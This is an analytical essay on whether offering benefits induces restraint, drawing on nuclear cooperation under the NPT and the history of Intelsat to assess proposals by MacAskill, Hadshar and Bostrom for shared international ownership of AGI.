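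A nuclear power programme involves foreign contracts, visible sites and usually inspectors, so intelligence agencies have more to watch. Miller tested whether this helps, using sixty declassified American assessments of fifteen countries' weapons programmes. The agencies underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of assessments when the country had a power programme and in 52 per cent when it did not. They overestimated it in 48 per cent of assessments when the country had a power programme and in 15 per cent when it did not. They were therefore correct in 37 per cent of assessments for countries with power programmes and 33 per cent for countries without, so power programmes seem to have made the agencies more suspicious but not much more accurate.

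Countries suspected of seeking a bomb can still come under pressure. Those seeking one faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years when they had a nuclear power programme, compared with 9 per cent of the years when they did not.

The agencies' focus on reactors also misled them. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq could be capable of building nuclear weapons by the 1990s only if another country sold it a large reactor fairly soon. Iraq secretly acquired enrichment technology instead, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

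Dependence on foreign fuel gives suppliers more direct leverage. Most power reactors use ordinary water and low-enriched uranium. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries ran nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for reactors of this type, and eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A government that breaks its promises therefore risks losing electricity as well as future aid.

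Taiwan is the clearest example. It began a weapons programme and then, in the 1970s, a nuclear power programme. It imported more than 80 per cent of its energy, mostly oil, and planned to replace much of that with power from reactors running on American fuel. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands over their nuclear work. Most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan had given up the weapons programme by the end of the decade.

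South Korea also gave up its weapons programme in the late 1970s, after the United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies and Canada threatened to withhold reactors unless South Korea abandoned a planned reprocessing plant.

In both places the weapons programme came first, so the offer of reactors had not secured restraint in advance. The threat of losing a nuclear supply they had come to need later helped persuade both governments to hold back. The United States also warned them that it might cut aid or end its military protection. For a government facing China or North Korea, losing that protection was probably the more frightening prospect.

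Sweden comes closer to being a case where civilian nuclear help encouraged restraint. Its planners originally wanted a civilian programme that would also produce plutonium for weapons. By 1963, officials had found that reactors using ordinary water and enriched uranium were more economical. These reactors produced plutonium that was less suitable for bombs, and their fuel had to come from the United States, subject to inspection. The United States kept the price of the fuel low partly to encourage this choice. The fuel supply was useful to Sweden, was kept fairly separate from the ability to make weapons, and could be withdrawn. Other considerations also helped turn Sweden against the bomb.

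A civilian programme can also create a domestic lobby against nuclear weapons. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, officials in Japan's nuclear industry opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb, because the discussion might endanger their plans to reprocess used fuel. Reprocessing also gives Japan much of what it would need to make a bomb. Japan is one of twenty-one countries that have developed enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring nuclear weapons, and fifteen of them had power programmes. A study that counts only weapons programmes will classify these countries as successes, although some of them could now build a bomb on fairly short notice.

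Miller calls Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea easy cases because all four were American allies or friends, and he uses them only to show that his explanation is plausible. Elsewhere the leverage failed. The United States never threatened sanctions against France's bomb programme. It imposed them on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other aims mattered more. South Africa's leaders had little reason to give up their bomb, because they believed that the sanctions, which were also directed at apartheid, would continue even if they did.

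### The effect of joining the treaty

Whether the NPT restrained its members is a separate question from whether reactors did. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that no country has made nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. The second part of the same series, *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that six of thirteen statistical studies linked membership with less proliferation, while the other seven had mixed results or found no significant link.

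The main difficulty in measuring the treaty's effect is that governments choose whether to join. Some never wanted a bomb and lost nothing by signing. Others wanted one but signed under pressure from allies, or to obtain nuclear technology, and were then held back by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In other countries, a later government regretted signing but feared the alarm that leaving would cause. The treaty restrained only the last two groups, but all three appear in the data as members without weapons programmes, and all have reason to claim that they never wanted the bomb.

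CSIS considers a 2016 study by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu the best attempt so far to deal with this problem. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year and then matched members with non-members that looked very similar. In the matched sample, the estimated yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, nearly a sixfold difference. (Both figures are much higher than Miller's, probably because he counted only the year in which a programme began and excluded the years in which it continued.)

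Matching accounts only for factors researchers can observe, and a government's secret desire for nuclear weapons is hard to observe. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. This is reasonably good evidence that NPT membership reduced the number of weapons programmes. It does not show that the civilian nuclear benefits did so, because members also accepted inspections, faced penalties for cheating and could see that most of their neighbours had made the same promise.

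*Signing Away the Bomb* (Kaplow 2022) tries to explain what its subtitle calls the "surprising success" of the nonproliferation regime. According to William & Mary's *Professor Kaplow Publishes New Book*, the puzzle is that the NPT has nearly universal membership and high compliance even though it lacks many usual features of effective international institutions. High compliance alone is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because compliance would also be high if most members had never wanted a bomb.

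But a treaty that mainly attracts countries already willing to forgo nuclear weapons can still be useful. In an earlier conference paper, Kaplow (2015) argued that several such agreements together provide information about what their members want. A country that can see its neighbour is not seeking a bomb has less reason to seek one itself. The treaty would then slow the spread of weapons without having to offer countries anything in return for restraint.

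### Other explanations of restraint

If civilian help had been a reward for restraint, suppliers should have favoured countries with good records on weapons. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, a companion study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann (2009) found very little sign that they did. Suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and democracies also favoured other democracies. For much of the period, then, a government could expect nuclear help because of whose side it was on, so it had little reason to think the help depended on restraint.

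This also makes the effects of help harder to study. An ally under American protection has less need of its own bomb, whereas an enemy's enemy may well have dangerous neighbours. If both receive help, some of the differences between countries that received it and those that did not will come from how secure they were rather than from the help.

*Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* reviews five broad reasons scholars have proposed for why states sign treaties limiting nuclear weapons: national security, outside pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty and domestic politics. Benefits are only one possible explanation, and good evidence supports at least three of the others.

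Alliances are the most obvious alternative explanation for nuclear restraint. Bleek and Lorber (2014) found evidence that a nuclear power's promise of protection reduces the recipient's incentive to build weapons. This would help explain the restraint of Japan and West Germany, which had both large civilian programmes and American protection. It is less useful for explaining Sweden's restraint, since Sweden stayed out of alliances throughout the Cold War.

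Pressure from the superpowers explains some of the rest. Historians writing for H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), an online forum for reviews of scholarship, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and not for noble reasons. They therefore find the usual account of the NPT too simple. In that account, most states gave up the bomb in exchange for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (Shaw, 2022) reviews a book by Rebecca Davis Gibbons that attributes the building and upkeep of the whole regime to American power.

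Many governments may not have wanted nuclear weapons. Miller lists twenty-eight countries that had nuclear power programmes at some point before 2010 and never pursued a bomb. Some of them, such as Belgium and Mexico, probably needed little persuading to go without one. But lack of interest cannot explain every case, because four of the twenty-eight, including Sweden and Switzerland, seriously considered pursuing a bomb.

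These explanations overlap too much to tell how much each contributed. Taiwan, for example, gave up its weapons programme under pressure from the United States, which both protected it and supplied its reactor fuel. Civilian benefits probably did persuade some governments to hold back, but mainly where the supplier had other means of pressure and the recipient already depended on the supplier. There is little evidence that the general promise in Article IV, without that dependence, changed the mind of a government that wanted a bomb.

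That need not be true of every offer. Spaniel, a political scientist who models nuclear negotiations mathematically, argues that states can make credible agreements in which one makes concessions and its rival does not build the bomb. Nuclear weapons are expensive, so both can gain if the first state concedes some of what the bomb would have won its rival, and the rival saves the cost of building it. The rival has to expect the concessions to continue, and they have to be worth about as much as the bomb minus its cost, which Article IV's technical aid never was.

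Trust in such offers has since weakened. *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (Miller, 2024) lists Iraq, Libya and Ukraine among the countries attacked after limiting their nuclear ambitions, and governments increasingly doubt that Washington will keep its side of a bargain. The United States also sells fewer reactors than it once did, so it has less to withhold. Miller expected it to keep enough leverage over Japan and South Korea, which rely on its protection. He was less confident about adversaries such as Iran, which would have to believe that sanctions would end if they complied.

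## Intelsat and shared ownership

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, made its customers part-owners of the system, whereas nuclear suppliers sold other countries reactors and fuel and could later cut off supplies. In 1964 the United States, most of western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to build a worldwide network of communications satellites together. The Baruch Plan had also proposed international ownership, but it was never carried out.

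Intelsat's members contributed capital and paid for the capacity they used. In exchange, they got telephone and television links, a return on their investment, technical data and votes. They did not have to give up any weapons. The closest the treaty came to restraining them was its stated aim of a single global commercial system, which implied that members would not build rival systems, although no article of the main agreement forbade this.

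*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, presents Intelsat as a promising model for AGI and explains the American motives for creating it. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race, and his officials hoped to reach developing countries before communism did. They also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with some directors chosen by the president, to set up a global satellite system with other nations.

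The Europeans considered threatening to build their own system, but realised they lacked the technology. Countries in that position give up very little by promising not to compete, so Intelsat's first years are a poor test of whether shared ownership leads to restraint.

### The rules of 1964

Each country's votes were based on its expected use of the satellites, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The American share was 61.0 per cent, according to the treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). MacAskill and Hadshar give 60.1 per cent, which must be wrong because the nineteen quotas add up to 100 only with the annex's figure. Britain had the second-largest share, 8.4 per cent. Later members could together hold at most 17 per cent, so the American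 share could never fall below about 50.6 per cent (MacAskill and Hadshar say 50.5).

Members usually agreed unanimously. When they did not, a simple majority settled ordinary matters, so the United States could decide alone. On fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, launches and large contracts, it also needed the support of partners with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5 per cent between them, so at the start at least one European country had to agree. But if certain matters, such as a particular contract or launch for the first global system, went undecided for sixty days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. Those three countries could meet that without Europe, so the Europeans could delay the early programme but not stop it.

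The treaty estimated the cost at $200 million. Each member paid a percentage of the cost, called its quota, and owned the same percentage of the satellites. On that estimate, the United States owed $122 million and Britain $16.8 million. Charges to users covered the running costs and a return on capital, which members received in proportion to their quotas.

The technical data were worth less than MacAskill and Hadshar suggest by listing free access to all inventions and information as a benefit. Members could freely use inventions that came out of Intelsat's contracts, but only for Intelsat's own system, and the treaty excluded anything to do with launchers. Engineers can adapt satellite launchers to carry nuclear warheads, so this exclusion kept the most dangerous capability from being shared.

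Intelsat delivered service quickly. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, about two years behind the treaty's target but in time to broadcast the moon landing. The industrial benefits went mostly to the United States. By 1972 it had supplied about 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital but received 92 per cent of its spending, mostly because American companies were ahead and won the contracts.

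### The terms from 1973

The Europeans accepted American control in 1964 partly because the agreement was temporary and promised them a renegotiation. The permanent treaty, published in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), came into force in February 1973. It capped any one member at 40 per cent of the votes on the board. Substantive decisions needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of voting weight. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could block a decision under the first rule but not the second, so it no longer had a certain veto. Comsat also had to stop managing the system by 1979.

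The United States said it would renegotiate its control of Intelsat, and it did. This is probably Intelsat's best evidence on whether a leading country can make a believable promise. But the United States had expected its lead to shrink anyway, and it had already made the decision it cared about most, which was to use satellites that stay above one point on the equator and so need only simple ground stations.

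The 1973 terms also let members build rival systems. A member planning one for international traffic had to consult the Assembly of Parties, where each country had one vote, about whether it was technically compatible and would avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly then had six months to issue recommendations. It could expel a member for failing to consult, but the treaty set no specific penalty for consulting and then ignoring the recommendations. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt.

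### When China and the Soviet Union joined

Taiwan held China's place in Intelsat until Taiwan withdrew in December 1976. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, the People's Republic joined on 16 August 1977 and declared Taiwan's earlier signature void. By then the network had covered the world for eight years. Membership did not bar China from having its own communications satellites, and it launched one in 1984.

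The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat until 18 July 1991, five months before it dissolved. A declassified CIA paper dates the first firm evidence of a Soviet-led alternative, Intersputnik, to a conference of socialist countries in April 1967. Intersputnik was founded in 1971 and stayed small.

Its size does not show that Intelsat held the Soviets back. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so the Soviets had little use for a worldwide system. Votes based on international telephone calls would also have given them very little say. And they could use Intelsat without joining. *Soviet Space Cooperation with Intelsat* describes the Soviet Union as a "non-owner user" that sent observers to meetings and showed interest in membership in 1985. Downing reports in *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication* that Intelsat had 108 members and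 reached nearly 170 countries. Because Intelsat sold its service to non-members, it had very little to withhold from them.

### Symphonie and Ariane

France and West Germany were members of Intelsat from the beginning, but a minority stake in an American-run network could not give them a satellite industry of their own. They designed a competitor, a pair of satellites called Symphonie. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* attributes the project to a mixture of technological, economic, political and prestige reasons.

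But they needed a rocket, and outside the Soviet bloc only the United States had a suitable one. A presidential directive of September 1965 had barred American help with foreign communications satellites that did not follow Intelsat's rules. When the Symphonie team asked for a launch in 1968, NASA agreed, for a fee, provided both sides accepted that the project was experimental. The team took this as a refusal to launch any commercial successor and chose a planned European rocket, Europa II, which was less certain and more expensive. Europa II failed in November 1971, and the Europeans cancelled it in April 1973.

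That left NASA as the only launch option. The two governments accepted its terms in June 1974, and NASA launched the satellites from Cape Canaveral in December 1974 and August 1975. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, the contract allowed experimental and humanitarian uses but no commercial ones, which ended the hope of competing with Intelsat.

European governments approved their own rocket, Ariane, in July 1973, eleven months before the launch agreement, so the agreement's terms cannot have been the cause, although people often say they were. Earlier American behaviour probably was one of the causes. In October 1970 Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, told the Europeans that the United States would launch a regional system of theirs unless Intelsat voted against it, which they took to mean a two-thirds vote against. Four months later he told them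 that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. In a memo in the National Archives, an American official worried that launching an independent Canadian satellite would leave the United States no grounds for refusing the Europeans.

But France wanted independence from the United States in any case, and Europeans had been working on rockets together since the early 1960s. In 1966 the United States offered to help with Europe's civilian launcher, partly hoping to draw money and engineers away from nuclear missiles. France tested its first nuclear ballistic missiles the following year.

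So American control of rockets was the main obstacle for Europe for about a decade, and it gave the Europeans a reason to end their dependence on the United States. Intelsat then helped them do so. A founder of Arianespace, which sells Ariane launches, recalls in Via Satellite (2026) that an order from Intelsat in 1977 made his plan for the company more credible.

### How the monopoly ended

Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and Europe's regional organisation, Eutelsat, launched its first in 1983. Intelsat's members raised few obstacles to such separate systems. The US Federal Communications Commission observed in a 1985 order, reproduced by the Japanese space agency JAXA, that Intelsat had judged each system case by case and had never set a clear threshold for significant economic harm.

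The decisive competition to Intelsat came from the United States. The US government had done the most to discourage competitors, but it changed its position once American companies wanted to compete. *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit* (Schwartz, 1986) describes how it had long opposed separate systems until President Reagan allowed them on 28 November 1984. The Federal Communications Commission conditionally approved three private rivals the next year.

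From 1988, undersea fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone traffic. MacAskill and Hadshar explain that competition forced Intelsat to cut prices on busy routes, and its equal-pricing rule extended the cuts to poorer countries, which would otherwise have paid far more. Rich members no longer wanted to support this arrangement, and with the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to court poorer countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

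A small treaty body, ITSO, still has 149 member states and is supposed to ensure that the company keeps serving the public. But the contract that protected service to poorer "lifeline" countries is no longer in force, and ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) calls for new measures to replace it. This is a discouraging precedent for promises to share the proceeds of AGI for generations, since satellite links for poor countries cost very little by comparison.

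### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar claim Intelsat shows that several countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance, and that both the United States and its allies gained more than if the United States had acted alone. They also admire how quickly it was set up. Only two years passed between the American law and the founding agreement, because few countries took part and they left the hardest questions for later. Weighted votes kept the United States in charge while giving its allies a real say.

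These claims are about allies, and the history supports them fairly well. MacAskill and Hadshar do not say that Intelsat induced a rival to show restraint, or that a joint AGI project would be a good idea. They leave open who should join, how to enforce commitments and how to share the benefits, including with non-members. They also ask how such a project could spread useful technology while withholding dangerous technology. A bargain with China would depend on the answers to these questions.

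MacAskill suggests an ownership structure in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note that he describes as work in progress and expects to be wrong in its details. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Other countries and large companies could buy a further 23 per cent in stages, though companies would get no votes.

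The last 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. To qualify, a country must verifiably refrain from training any AI model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations without the project's permission, and must not attack members, including by cyberattack. Qualifying countries could also buy access to approved models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries outside the arrangement would lose all AI-related trade. Like O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, the plan combines a reward with a threat, but it specifies the size of the reward.

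### China's free share

If about 190 countries qualify, each gets 5 ÷ 190, or about 0.03 per cent, from the equal half. China has roughly 17 per cent of the world's people, so it gets about 0.86 per cent from the other half, for a total free share of about 0.9 per cent.

How much that share is worth depends on how much the project makes. If it made $1 trillion a year, China would receive about $9 billion, or some $6 per person. If AGI did much of the world's work and the project made $20 trillion a year, China would receive nearly $180 billion. MacAskill and Hadshar argue more generally that when the total is enormous, a small fraction may be enough to secure agreement.

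A rival government would also compare its share with the others. The United States would own nearly sixty times as much as China, although it would have to pay for its stake. If AGI brings military and political power as well as money, every increase in the total would make China richer but also widen the gap between it and the United States. A 0.9 per cent share seems unlikely to persuade a government that believes it could build AGI itself. The loss of trade might matter more, as would the promise about sovereignty if China believed it.

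The voting rules make it harder to believe. Major decisions, including whether a country is in good standing, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would have 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to make these decisions without anybody else. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit for members, so China's free share apparently carries no vote. MacAskill wants China to join and buy equity, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. Even if China bought the entire 23 per cent, it would have only about 24 per cent, too little to block a major decision.

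The project could also change the training limit as algorithms improve, so China would be promising to obey a limit that others may lower. MacAskill does include protections against an American seizure of the project, but they all protect the founders. For example, data centres with shutdown switches would be located in several countries, and encrypted models would be divided among the founders.

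### Military uses, leaks and copied models

The armed forces ran their own classified satellites, so Intelsat could share a commercial system without giving away much of military value. Military and civilian uses of AGI may be harder to separate, and MacAskill and Hadshar accept that this makes a joint project harder. They suggest limiting full access to a few trusted founding members, and hope that AI might one day monitor how people use the models. Limiting membership makes sense if the aim is to keep allies together, but it does nothing to reassure the countries left out.

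A project with more members also has more places where secrets can leak. One reader told the authors that preventing leaks might be impossible, and that the danger could be enough to rule out the idea. They replied that some spread of the technology would be good because it would keep power from concentrating, and that the project could demand strong security and share only part of its information. They added that member countries would have less reason to build frontier AI themselves. Symphonie is evidence against this, since France and West Germany built it despite being founding members of Intelsat.

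Even without a leak, a customer can learn a lot from a model by using it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The Next Web (September 2026) reported in "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms..." that three American security agencies had accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters (November 2026) reported in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers thought it was one factor among several.

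This is a serious problem for MacAskill's plan, because access to models is one of the benefits it offers. The project would restrict access and choose which models to open, which should help. But the more useful the access is, the more a customer can learn from it, whereas Intelsat's customers did not learn to build satellites by making telephone calls. A developer that copies a strong model may also need less computing power and so stay below the training limit.

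### Open shareholding

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a looser alternative, which he calls open global investment. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares. Rivals such as China would be welcome to invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, and companies might reserve the high-vote shares for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules.

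Bostrom mainly argues that property law is older and sturdier than any treaty written specially for AGI, and that companies already work in roughly this way. Foreign owners would also have a reason to defend the company against seizure. They would still have to trust the host government, which could tax the profits, take over the company or forbid it to sell its best systems abroad. Bostrom wants that government to promise not to seize the company or single it out for punitive taxes, and suggests putting data centres in other countries to make seizure harder.

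A purchased stake of 20 per cent would be worth far more to China than a free 0.9 per cent, but buying it would not oblige China to stop anything. Bostrom concedes that such a stake is certainly not enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, though it might make them hurry less. He thinks it could be the deciding factor if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing to AGI carried an extreme risk of catastrophe for everyone.
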